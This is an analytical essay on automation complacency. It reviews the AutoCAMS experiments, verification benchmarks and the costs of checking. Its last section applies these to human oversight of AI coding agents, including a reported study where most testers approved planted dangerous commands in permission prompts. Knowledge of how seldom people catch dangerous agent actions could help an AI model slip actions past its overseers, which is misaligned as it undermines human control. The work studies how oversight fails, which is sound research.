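### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses have separate effects

An aid like the one in AutoCAMS can fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by not announcing a fault. If how much people check depended on their trust in the aid as a whole, either failure should make them more careful about everything. Bahner and colleagues designed their experiment to test this.

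During training, half of the students had an aid that failed to announce two of the ten faults. These students also had to record every fault, and the experimenters told them after each training unit how well they had done, so they could not overlook the failures. The experimenters told the other half only that the aid could fail, and their aid announced all ten faults.

In the test session, the students who had experienced missed alarms checked the system's readings about a third more often than the other group when the aid was silent (19.06 against 14.43 clicks a minute), though the difference only just reached statistical significance. However, they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more fully, and they were about as likely to accept a wrong one.

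Bahner and colleagues also summarise a 2006 experiment in which some students saw wrong diagnoses during training. These students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but they did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. The second finding is weaker on its own because it came from an exploratory analysis, but Bahner and colleagues then predicted the reverse pattern for missed alarms and found it in their 2008 experiment.

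Researchers on simpler warning systems had already drawn a similar distinction. They use "compliance" for acting when a warning sounds and "reliance" for taking no precautions when it doesn't, and several studies suggest that false alarms and missed alarms affect the two differently. In 1996, however, Muir and Moray found that distrust could spread from one function of a system to another. The AutoCAMS students seem to have judged each function separately, which is sensible if the functions differ in reliability. The feedback loops would then have to operate separately too, so an operator could grow careless about an aid's alarms while still checking all its diagnoses.

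The missed alarms also affected whether the students noticed faults. In the test session, the aid did not announce the tenth fault. Eighty percent of the students who had only received a general warning failed to notice the fault before conditions became extremely critical, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

Three faults later, the aid missed another one. This time 22 percent of the warned students failed to notice it, and the figure for the other group was still 18 percent. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the other group had from two during training. This fault was probably not just easier to spot than the first one the aid missed, because the other group did no better on it.

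The percentages are consistent with eight of ten people against two of 11 for the first missed alarm, and two of nine against two of 11 for the second. With such small groups, one or two people could change the figures considerably. The students who caught the first unannounced fault also did not differ significantly from those who missed it in how much they had been checking. If closer watching prevented the errors, these two groups should have differed too. The sample may have been too small to show a difference, or counting clicks may be too crude a measure, since somebody can click often but rarely open the reading that shows the fault.

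Later work suggests that training with only one kind of automation failure may leave operators unprepared for another. In another process-control simulation, 45 people each trained for three and a half hours with automation that worked perfectly, sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or sometimes missed them, and were tested a week later. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the diagnostic system failed. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function.

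*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure still accepted a wrong diagnosis. But the results suggest that experiencing a failure reduces automation bias more than hearing about one does.

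### Short sessions and high scores

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that complacency in real work develops over months and years, while their experiments had to reproduce it in a couple of hours. The small number of cases is as much of a problem as the short time. An aid that is wrong one time in ten still has a 12 percent chance of giving 20 correct diagnoses in a row, so the students had only modest grounds for confidence even after the longest run in these experiments. An operator who has seen an aid get thousands of diagnoses right has much stronger grounds for confidence, and might check much less.

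The students' recent training and warning, and their knowledge that they were in a study, would also tend to keep them checking often. The experiments are therefore better evidence that checking need not decline within a few hours than that it stays level in the long run.

In the two 2012 experiments, the score for necessary readings started in the low nineties and did not decline. It had room to fall, so the high starting point doesn't fully explain the lack of a decline. But the score ignores repeated looks and gives a quick glance the same credit as careful study, so it can miss some losses of care. A fall in the score would not necessarily mean that operators were at fault either, since checking less can be sensible when an aid proves reliable.

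Averages can also hide differences in how people change. In the sleep-loss experiment, the average share of necessary readings did not change significantly between blocks, by day or by night. But the experimenters looked back at the earlier checking of 16 students who had encountered a wrong diagnosis near the end of a daytime session. The nine who rejected the diagnosis had checked carefully throughout, while the seven who accepted it had checked less and less.

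This is the closest match in the AutoCAMS work to the decline that the positive loop predicts, but it appeared in fewer than half of a small group. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis grouped the students by their final outcome and included their checking of the wrong diagnosis as the last point in the series, so a lapse on that one fault could account for part of the apparent trend.

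## Do operators who check less accept more wrong diagnoses?

A task analysis can show that an operator skipped a reading, but not whether skipping it did any harm. If people who open half the listed readings catch as many of the aid's mistakes as people who open all of them, a low verification score is no reason to worry. The AutoCAMS experiments can be used to test this because the aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of each one, and the experimenters recorded who followed it (a commission error).

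### Checking on earlier faults

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran the first experiment to use the verification score. Five of their 24 participants (21 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis. According to Manzey and colleagues, these five had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly.

In the experiment on missed alarms, Bahner and colleagues found a much higher error rate, with 17 of the 23 students (74 percent) following the aid's wrong diagnosis of the last of 14 faults. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, these 17 had opened 49 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 percent for the six who caught the error. The published test (*F*(1, 21) = 15.01) implies that the difference between the two groups accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in people's average checking scores. Because this checking came before the wrong diagnosis,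 accepting the diagnosis can't have caused the low scores.

Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked less only when it came to verifying diagnoses. In quiet periods, they had clicked on the readings about as often as those who rejected it, and they did not miss significantly more of the unannounced faults.

The daytime session of the sleep-loss experiment shows the same pattern. The seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 75.5 percent of the necessary readings over the session, against 94.9 percent for the nine who rejected it. These figures include the wrong diagnosis itself, for which the two groups opened 61.5 and 100 percent. If the analysis gave the wrong diagnosis the same weight as each of the three blocks of correct diagnoses, excluding it leaves roughly 80 and 93 percent, a smaller but still clear gap.

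These comparisons don't show that fuller checking prevents errors, because a student who understands the life-support system well may both open more readings and interpret them better. Comparisons in which the experimenters changed the conditions are more informative. Sixteen students were given the wrong diagnosis by day and 16 at night. People opened more of the necessary readings at night, and only one of the night-time students accepted the diagnosis, compared with seven of the daytime students (exact test, *p* = 0.04). An early failure of the aid also led to fuller checking and fewer errors. But students who are tired or have just seen the aid fail may also read each value more carefully, and that could have prevented the errors.

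### Complete checks that failed

The first 2012 experiment fits the simple account much less well. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis: six of the 14 whose aid gave only a diagnosis, seven of the 14 whose aid also listed the actions, and five of the 14 with the most automated aid. The last group had skipped the most steps on complex faults but made the fewest errors, though a difference of one or two people is weak evidence.

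The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed it correctly. If the aid had made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would be about 2 percent (exact test).

Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair had first opened every reading needed to expose the contradiction between the diagnosis and the state of the system. The other seven had checked incompletely. On this fault, the share of necessary readings opened did not differ significantly between students who made the error and students who didn't. If the list of necessary readings is the standard, Moray and Inagaki would have to call the 11 eutactic.

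To know how much a complete check helped, one would also need to know how many of the 24 students who caught the error had made one. Manzey and colleagues don't give this number, but it is possible to work out what different answers would mean:

- If all 24 had checked completely, then 11 of 35 complete checkers made the error (31 percent), and so did all seven incomplete ones. Complete checking would have helped a great deal.
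- If only 15 of the 24 had, then 11 of 26 complete checkers made the error (42 percent), as did seven of 16 incomplete ones (44 percent). Complete checking would have made almost no difference.

Either way, at least three in ten of the students who opened everything still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Complete checks also failed in other experiments, though less often:

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of those, had opened everything needed |
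|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms, 2008 | 17 of 23 | About a fifth |
| First 2012 experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 |
| Second 2012 experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 |
| Sleep loss, daytime session | 7 of 16 | No more than 4 |

The last entry is a calculation. Seven people can't average 61.5 percent unless at least three of them left something out.

Checking varied much less among students in the first 2012 experiment than in 2008, which might explain why the score predicted errors in 2008 but not in that experiment. The 2008 students differed widely in how much they checked, while the 2012 students completed 93.5 percent of the necessary checks on average. The choice of list may matter too. The 2008 score counted all relevant readings, and a student who opens readings that aren't strictly needed is perhaps trying to understand the fault instead of working through a procedure.

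The error rates are hard to compare. Each student received only one wrong diagnosis, at the end, and some wrong diagnoses are probably easier to spot than others. Only the first 2012 experiment included a group without an aid to show how hard the fault was to diagnose, so part of the 74 percent in 2008 may reflect a difficult fault.

### Time spent on each reading

Manzey and colleagues compared the students who caught the error with those who missed it and found that they differed in the time they spent per reading. While the aid was right, both groups spent about the same time on each reading they opened. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading, while the others spent about as long as before (*F*(3, 117) = 11.36, *p* < 0.01, for the difference in how the groups changed).

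This suggests that the second group never noticed the contradiction. Somebody who saw that a reading didn't fit, and then decided to trust the aid anyway, would probably hesitate first. Nobody could have identified these students from their earlier pace either, because it was normal.

However, catching the error may have caused the slowdown rather than resulted from it. A student who sees a reading that doesn't fit has to work out what is wrong before ordering a different repair, and that takes time even if the student's first look was no more careful than anyone else's. The analysis also grouped all 18 students who made the error, including the seven who had skipped something, so it doesn't isolate the students who checked everything and still made the error. Manzey and colleagues accepted that these data were not fully conclusive, and in their second experiment they asked people what they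 had seen.

### What the students could report

In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. The student then answered a questionnaire about which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The experimenters compared the answers with the log of mouse clicks.

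Reichenbach and colleagues first reported that the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis fell into three groups. Six had not opened all the information they needed to check the diagnosis. Four had opened all of it but could not correctly report what they had seen. One had opened all of it and knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

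Three of the four students whose recall failed said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. They would have seen a standard flow if the aid had been right. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the student had opened both, according to the log.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They compare it with inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Earlier research had found similar lapses. People missed failures on superimposed displays, and in a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

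Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. The difference between four of 77 and four of five is far too large to be chance, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The students who rejected the diagnosis had just used the odd reading to reach their decision, which would make it easy to remember. A better comparison would stop the simulation after a correct diagnosis and ask the same questions. If careful checkers often forget an unremarkable reading within seconds, failing to recall one is weak evidence of inattention.

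### Why a complete check might fail

Inattention is the explanation that Manzey and colleagues prefer, but there are others.

One explanation is that students saw the contradiction and discounted it. Only one of the five complete checkers in the second experiment clearly did so, and the steady pace in the first experiment is also evidence against it. But five people is a very small sample. Four of them could not report the readings, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 99 percent for the true share who could not. Discounting could therefore be rare, or it could account for most failures of this kind.

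Students may also have misread the values because they expected the aid to be right. Manzey and colleagues think that confirmation bias (reading evidence as support for what one already believes) is unlikely, as is a failure to understand the readings, because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. The success of the group without an aid suggests that the students could understand the readings, but it is much weaker evidence against confirmation bias, since that group had no diagnosis to bias their reading. Three students reported exactly the value that the wrong diagnosis implied. It is at least as likely that they saw what they expected as that they took in nothing and, when asked, gave the value that made sense. A questionnaire given after the decision can't show which happened.

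Another possible explanation is that some students kept opening the readings out of obedience or habit after they had stopped expecting to find anything. The experimenters had told them to check every diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues remark that those who missed the error went on cross-checking "as instructed in the training" but no longer put attention into it. Opening a reading takes one click, so a student who did this would still have a high verification score. This would explain how, in the first 2012 experiment, students could complete nearly all of the necessary checks while 43 percent of them accepted a wrong diagnosis.

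This account is compatible with inattention, but it also predicts that without the instruction to check, such students would open far fewer readings and make about as many errors as before. All the AutoCAMS experiments included the instruction, so none of them can test this prediction.

An experiment could test whether inattention or discounting is more common by making students type in each value they open to check a diagnosis. The side task in AutoCAMS already makes them type in the carbon dioxide level, which they can't do without reading it. Typing in the other values should mostly eliminate errors due to inattention, but students who knowingly overrule the readings would continue to do so.

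### What a count of opened readings can measure

AutoCAMS hides each reading until the operator opens it, so a student who never opened the nitrogen flow did not see its value. A student who did open it had the value on screen for up to ten seconds but may not have read it. The verification score is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how thoroughly someone checked, since even an operator with a high score may not have fully verified the diagnosis.

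A low score doesn't always lead to an error either. Manzey and colleagues note that almost all the students who had never seen the aid fail neglected some checking, yet only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. Luck may be part of the reason. Another part is that the benchmark defines the necessary readings as those an operator needs to confirm a correct diagnosis, and it can take fewer to expose a wrong one.

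In the invented example of the tank, the aid reports a blocked outlet pipe, and the operator needs both the outflow and the pump reading to confirm it. If the pump has actually failed, an operator who opens only the pump reading catches the mistake at once, while one who opens only the outflow sees the low flow that a blocked pipe would cause and accepts the diagnosis. Both score 50 percent, so the score doesn't show whether an operator skipped the reading that would have revealed the mistake.

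For the same reason, the count of incomplete checks may include some cases of looking without seeing. In the two 2012 experiments, 13 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had left at least one reading unopened. This may not explain all 13 errors, because some of these students may have opened the reading that contradicted the aid, failed to take it in, and skipped a different one. Telling these cases apart would require knowing which readings each of the 13 skipped.

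## How far does the verdict depend on the benchmark?

The students in the first 2012 experiment can count as increasingly complacent, steady or increasingly skeptical, depending on the benchmark used to judge the same mouse clicks.

### Relevant or necessary readings

Bahner and colleagues treated a lower score on the relevant readings as greater complacency, so by their definition the 2012 students became more complacent from block to block. The students' score on the necessary readings stayed about the same. Manzey and colleagues considered this second score the stricter measure, and they called the fall in the first an optimisation that made verification less demanding without harming diagnosis.

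The claim about harm has little evidence behind it. The aid was right about all 18 faults over which the decline occurred, so a student who opened no readings would also have ordered the right repair every time. The only real test was the wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. This doesn't show whether the dropped readings would have prevented the mistake.

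The shorter list is sufficient only if operators take in every value they open. Suppose a wrong diagnosis conflicts with one necessary reading and one that is merely relevant, and an operator takes in 60 percent of the values they open. If they open only the necessary reading, they catch the mistake 60 percent of the time. If they open both, they catch it 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), assuming lapses on the two readings are independent. The extra reading adds nothing for an operator who takes in every value or one who takes in none. Most operators are probably somewhere in between, so the longer list is more useful than the word "optimisation" suggests.

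### What a check costs and what it saves

Neither list shows whether checking was worth the time, which depends partly on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. The experimenters put no value on that harm and paid each student a flat €70 for completing the study. The following example therefore takes only the failure rate from the experiment and uses invented figures for the rest.

The aid was wrong on one of 19 faults. Suppose that a full check takes 10 seconds and always exposes a wrong diagnosis, and that accepting a wrong diagnosis costs *L* seconds. An operator who never checks loses an average of *L*/19 seconds per fault, so checking pays when

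*L*/19 > 10, or *L* > 190 seconds.

If a wrong diagnosis costs 60 seconds, the average loss from not checking is about 3 seconds per fault, and the eutactic operator never checks. If it costs 600 seconds, the average loss is about 32 seconds, and the eutactic operator always checks. The students completed 93.5 percent of the necessary checks, which makes them very skeptical in the first case and slightly complacent in the second.

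Ten seconds is a plausible time for checking the simplest faults, which required two readings, because the students spent roughly three to six seconds on each. A 20-second check would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis wasted more than 380 seconds.

One could take *L* from the simulation itself. A wrong repair order wastes the 60 seconds of the repair, and the operator then has to find the real fault. If that takes another minute, the loss is 120 seconds, which is still below 190. So if all that mattered were how long a subsystem stayed broken, the students would have done better to accept every diagnosis. Few people would accept that nothing else matters, since the simulation represents a spacecraft whose crew needs oxygen. But to call the students complacent by a standard based on losses, somebody has to decide how much worse a wrong repair is than two lost minutes.

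The break-even loss also varies widely between the AutoCAMS experiments, because the aid's failure rate did. Keeping the invented ten-second check gives these figures:

| Experiment and group | Wrong diagnoses | Loss above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms, 2008 | 1 of 12 | 120 seconds |
| First 2012 experiment | 1 of 19 | 190 seconds |
| Second 2012 experiment, 5 correct diagnoses | 1 of 6 | 60 seconds |
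| The same, with an early failure | 2 of 7 | 35 seconds |
| Second 2012 experiment, 20 correct diagnoses | 1 of 21 | 210 seconds |
| The same, with an early failure | 2 of 22 | 110 seconds |

If a wrong diagnosis loses a student 100 seconds, students in the groups with five correct diagnoses should have checked and those in the groups with 20 should not. But all students without an early failure had the same experience of the aid for the first five faults, and the experimenters had told them all to expect five blocks. A benchmark computed from the finished session would therefore produce different verdicts for the same behaviour on the same evidence. By contrast, Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum for the flight simulation barely changed with reliability.

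### When a partial check is best

The calculation so far treats checking as all or nothing, but operators can stop partway. Suppose that fully checking a diagnosis requires three readings and that a wrong diagnosis wastes 300 seconds. The first reading takes 3 seconds and exposes 80 percent of wrong diagnoses. The other two take 7 seconds together and expose the rest.

Opening the first reading takes 3 seconds and saves an average of 0.8 × 300/19, or about 12.6 seconds. If the reading agrees with the aid, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong falls from one in 19 to one in 91. Opening the other two would then take 7 seconds and save only about 3.3 seconds on average. The best plan is therefore to open one reading and stop. An operator who did so would be eutactic despite a verification score of 33 percent.

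This affects how to judge the students with the most automated aid, who tended to open the readings for complex faults but skip the interventions. Skipping the interventions could be sensible if the aid rarely confuses the two diagnoses they distinguish, but if that is the aid's most common mistake, the interventions are the most valuable part of the check. The students could not know which was true, because they had never seen the aid make a mistake.

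The standard also depends on how often checks work. In the first 2012 experiment, at least 11 of every 35 complete checks failed to expose the wrong diagnosis. If a check works at most 24 times in 35, it is worthwhile only when a wrong diagnosis is as bad as losing more than about 277 seconds, instead of 190. Oddly, this makes inattentive operators easier to excuse for not checking, because their checks are less likely to work. The benchmark should therefore assume the attention that an operator could reasonably give, and count any shortfall as a separate failing.

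### What the operator can know

The true failure rate is known only after the session, so operators have to estimate it from what they have seen so far.

Suppose that an operator starts with no idea how good the aid is and treats every failure rate *f* from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (a uniform prior). The chance of seeing *n* correct diagnoses in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so high failure rates become less and less plausible as *n* grows. Averaging *f* with these weights gives

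expected failure rate = ∫ *f*(1 − *f*)ⁿ d*f* / ∫ (1 − *f*)ⁿ d*f* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After five correct diagnoses the expected failure rate is 1/7, and after 20 it is 1/22. With a ten-second check, the break-even loss rises from 70 seconds to 220.

If a wrong diagnosis wastes 150 seconds, this operator should check every diagnosis until 14 in a row have been correct, and then stop checking. The operator's verification score would fall from 100 percent to zero. That would look like a severe case of the learned carelessness that Reichenbach and colleagues describe, but the operator would have been eutactic throughout. So when an operator checks less over time, the optimal rate of checking may have fallen too.

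The students did not behave like this, because they kept opening the necessary readings at the same rate. Measured against a falling optimum, a constant rate of checking becomes more skeptical over time. The verdicts on the first 2012 experiment are therefore as follows:

| Benchmark | Verdict on the students | Trend over the 18 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant readings | Complacent | Increasingly complacent |
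| Necessary readings | Slightly complacent | Steady |
| Cost, with a loss of 60 seconds and a known failure rate | Very skeptical | Steady |
| Cost, with a loss of 600 seconds and a known failure rate | Slightly complacent | Steady |
| Cost, with a loss of 150 seconds and a failure rate learned from a uniform prior | Slightly complacent, then very skeptical | Increasingly skeptical |

The same reasoning applies to the early failure in the second 2012 experiment. After one wrong diagnosis and *n* correct ones, the expected failure rate is 2/(*n* + 3), which is 1/4 when *n* is five and 2/23 when *n* is 20. The corresponding break-even losses are 40 and 115 seconds. So if a wrong diagnosis loses the operator between 115 and 220 seconds, then after 20 correct diagnoses an operator who saw an early failure should still be checking, and one who did not should have stopped. The students' checking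 levels differed in this direction, but only slightly, at 97.4 percent with an early failure and 92.0 percent without one. Estimated failure rates alone would not explain why both groups checked so much.

A uniform prior describes these students poorly, however. It implies that they initially expected half of the aid's diagnoses to be wrong, but the experimenters had told them that its reliability was high, and they had seen it diagnose every practice fault correctly. Suppose instead that they expected one wrong diagnosis in 20, and gave that expectation the weight of 20 diagnoses already seen. The expected failure rate is then 1/25 after five correct diagnoses and 1/40 after 20, so the break-even loss rises from 250 seconds to 400. If a wrong diagnosis loses them 150 seconds, they should never check. If it loses them 300, they should stop after 11 correct diagnoses, and if it loses them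 600, they should still be checking when the session ends. The optimum falls during the session only for some values of the loss, so a researcher who sees checking decline can't assume that the decline was rational.

AutoCAMS also makes it unusually easy to learn how reliable the aid is, because the alarm shows after each repair whether the diagnosis was right. Many real systems give no such feedback, or give it months later, so an operator who stops checking can't assume that the unchecked diagnoses were right.

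The calculation also assumes that the aid never changes, but equipment ages and software updates can introduce errors. If only the last 20 diagnoses are evidence of how the aid performs now, the expected failure rate from a uniform prior never falls below 1/22. An operator who stands to lose more than 220 seconds should then keep checking, however long the run of successes.

### Can one trust a computed optimum?

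Judging operators by what they could know is an established approach in research on divided attention. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty* (Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta, 2021) models drivers who switch their gaze between the road and a search task on an in-car display. The modeled driver grows less certain of the car's position in the lane while looking at the display, and learns by trial and error when to look back. Its behavior fitted data from people in a driving simulator, including how they responded to higher speeds and harder searches.

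Jokinen and colleagues define the optimum relative to a driver's goals, beliefs and mental limits, and note that it can produce both safe and unsafe driving. If the model gives more weight to finding the target, it may search better and drive worse. In Moray and Inagaki's terms, a driver with bad priorities could be eutactic by their own standard and still endanger everyone else. A benchmark for complacency should therefore use the operator's evidence but not necessarily their values. Whoever is responsible for the plant or the aircraft has to decide how bad an error would be.

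Even when people agree on the values, the model used to compute an optimum can be wrong. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which people had eight minutes to direct simulated robots to collect tokens from a building. Their score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots left inside. The researchers used data from earlier participants to compute which robots an operator controlling eight should attend to in each minute. Their model predicted that following this scheme would raise the score by nearly three points.

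Twelve new participants then tried the scheme, and they scored no better when the computer used it to choose the robots than when they chose for themselves. Crandall and colleagues traced much of the prediction error to two small changes. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one part of the task from 20 seconds to 15. People also took 1.6 seconds longer with each robot when the computer had chosen it, apparently because they had to work out what the robot was doing.

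If the researchers had used the computed scheme as a normative benchmark, they would have marked down participants who departed from it, even though those participants scored about as well as the ones who followed it. The break-even figures for AutoCAMS come from a much simpler model and could easily be further off. They show that the verdict changes with the costs, but not which verdict is right.

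### The instruction to check

One could argue that none of this matters in AutoCAMS, because the experimenters told the students to check every diagnosis. By that standard, a student who skipped a reading needed for the check did too little, even if the check wasn't worth the effort.

But the instruction also changes what the score measures. A student who completes every check may be worried about the aid or may simply be doing what the experimenter asked, and one who skips a reading may have grown too trusting or may have thought the instruction excessive for an aid that is nearly always right. The flat payment probably made students more likely to follow the instruction, because with no bonus for speed and no penalty for a wrong repair, they had little reason to skip a check except the effort and the side tasks.

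The verification score therefore partly measures compliance with a rule. This would help explain why the students kept opening the necessary readings while their trust rose, and why the two groups in the second experiment stayed so close. It also limits what the scores can show about workplaces. Operators there have usually heard similar rules, but they also have production targets and supervisors who notice delays, and they may have seen colleagues skip the same checks without consequence.

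An experimenter could separate compliance from judgment by varying the instructions. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) took a step in this direction in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*. They trained people on a simulated process-control task, with instructions designed to make some more attentive than others, and gave them several routine faults before one that came with an additional failure.

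A more direct test would be to tell one group to check everything, and to tell another only how much pay they would lose for each second of delay and each wrong repair. The second group's optimal amount of checking could then be calculated from those penalties and the evidence they had seen. If they checked far less than that, they would be undersampling by a standard that doesn't depend on following instructions. If they checked about that much, the missing readings in the earlier experiments would look more like failures to follow a rule.

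### The case for complete checks

Moray complained that researchers in the early experiments inferred poor monitoring from missed failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* holds that the AutoCAMS experiments answer this complaint because they measure checking separately from its outcome. This is an advance, since the scores come mostly from faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, where no error could have influenced them, and the list of readings to check came from an analysis of the faults rather than from what successful students did.

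Moray and Inagaki also wanted the standard to be optimal, however, and checking a complete list of readings is optimal only when an error does much more harm than the time lost to checking. Defenders of the AutoCAMS benchmark can reply that this is usually true in safety-critical work. Suppose that a wrong repair does as much harm as losing ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. A ten-second check is then worthwhile as long as the aid is wrong more often than once in 3,600 diagnoses. An operator who started with a uniform prior over the aid's error rate would need to see about 3,600 correct diagnoses in a row before it made sense to stop checking, far more than any laboratory session includes. For the spacecraft that AutoCAMS represents, a complete check of every diagnosis seems about right.

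Not knowing how much harm an error would do is also an argument for complete checks. Over the 19 faults in the first 2012 experiment, checking everything would take 190 seconds at the invented rate, whether or not the checks were needed. Checking nothing would allow the harm from the one wrong diagnosis, and that harm has no upper limit. An organisation that can't estimate the harm may sensibly prefer to spend a known amount of time on checks. A fixed rule also doesn't rely on operators' estimates of rare events, and it is easier to audit than their judgment.

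This defense is weaker when checks compete with other safety work. The downside of a check is then no longer just a known number of seconds, because the operator may miss something more serious elsewhere. Operators in a control room with dozens of automated aids could not apply the rule to all of them. To decide which ones to check, they would need a standard that accounts for the work each check displaces.

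### Findings that hold under every benchmark

Whether the AutoCAMS students checked enough overall depends on the benchmark. Comparisons between groups depend on it less. Students who had seen the aid fail early opened more of the necessary readings than those who had not, and because both groups had the same list of necessary readings, this difference holds whatever level of checking was right. The benchmark matters only for deciding whether the extra checking was an improvement.

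The pattern in what students stopped opening also doesn't depend on the costs. If students were going to check less, it was sensible to drop the readings that were merely useful.

Differences between individuals are harder to explain as good judgment. In the 2008 experiment on missed alarms, students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 percent for those who rejected it, though both groups had the same aid and the same warning. If one amount of checking was best for everyone, at least one group was far from it, though the figures alone don't show which. Jokinen and colleagues would allow the best amount to vary with a person's speed and beliefs, but it would have to vary a great deal for both groups to be right.

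Researchers can sometimes show, without computing an optimum, that people used their attention badly, by pointing to a better option that those people clearly had. In an earlier experiment by Crandall and colleagues, 16 people managed robot teams of different sizes and scored worse on average with eight robots than with six. They could have left two robots idle, but only three people used fewer robots than they had.

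The same reasoning applies to students who opened every necessary reading but took in too little to notice the contradiction. They spent the time to check and got no protection from it. If a wrong diagnosis was serious enough to justify checking, they should have read the values, and if it wasn't, they need not have opened the readings. The verification score counts this as checking well, which only a benchmark that rewards opening a reading for its own sake would do.

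## Are people who check AI advice measured against a benchmark?

People who check AI advice are rarely measured against a benchmark. Most experiments that give people advice from a chatbot or a machine-learning model measure whether they accept the advice, not how they check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by what they measured, and nearly all measured reliance on the advice, while many left out verification. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) notes that computing research treats overreliance as excessive trust instead of comparing reliance with an optimal level of use. A few recent studies compute what a rational user would do, but none compares how much people choose to check with how much they should.

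### Dangerous commands that people approved

A large study of human checking published in August 2026 infers complacency from missed failures, as early studies did. It tested how people supervise coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for a user and often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

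This looks like the decline that the AutoCAMS experiments mostly did not find. But the experimenters recorded only the decision, so a tester who approved the command may not have read it, may have read it without seeing the danger, or may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. People who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, in which case the figure for later prompts would partly reflect which testers were left.

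Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that many approve by reflex. That may well be true, but someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. Users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, or because they more often want something different from what a plan offers.

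### Recording what people open

Chatbots that cite sources make some checking easy to record. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often people hovered over or clicked on the references in chatbot answers. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. People were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The rates are low, but they don't show that people checked too little without an optimal rate for comparison.

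*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) is more informative because it compares checking on right and wrong answers. When the chatbot showed its uncertainty about individual relations within an answer, participants clicked links for 11.8 percent of correct answers and 20.4 percent of incorrect ones. They also averaged 0.16 web searches for correct answers and 0.34 for incorrect ones. Without the uncertainty display, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People with limited time should check the answers most likely to be wrong, so the display seems to have helped participants direct their checks better, whatever the right total number of checks was.

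Other experiments vary how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easier. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants in these experiments did engage more when verification took less effort or when errors seemed more serious. This shows that people adjust in the right direction, but they may still check less than they should, because someone who always checked half as much as they should would also check more when checking got easier.

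More effort doesn't always help. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to defer more to incorrect advice.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The best field data on how user oversight changes with experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

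Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions is some evidence for that, because a user who has stopped watching has little reason to interrupt. But interruptions could also rise because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, or because experienced users attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching a mistake. Users made 17 percent of them because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7 percent because they already had enough help to continue alone.

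Approving fewer actions is undersampling mainly when a later check can't replace the approval. A user reviewing finished code can find and undo an agent's bad file edit, but a review after the agent has emailed a customer comes too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agent actions through its public API were irreversible. This suggests that approving every action is usually unnecessary, though a rare irreversible action could still do enough harm to justify checking it.

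Dropping approvals may also remove less protection than it seems to. If people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, as the testers did, they give most approvals without taking in the command, much as students opened AutoCAMS readings without taking them in. So for at least some experienced users, less approval probably means a different way of monitoring. We can't tell from the data whether they monitor enough, because nobody has calculated how often they should check.

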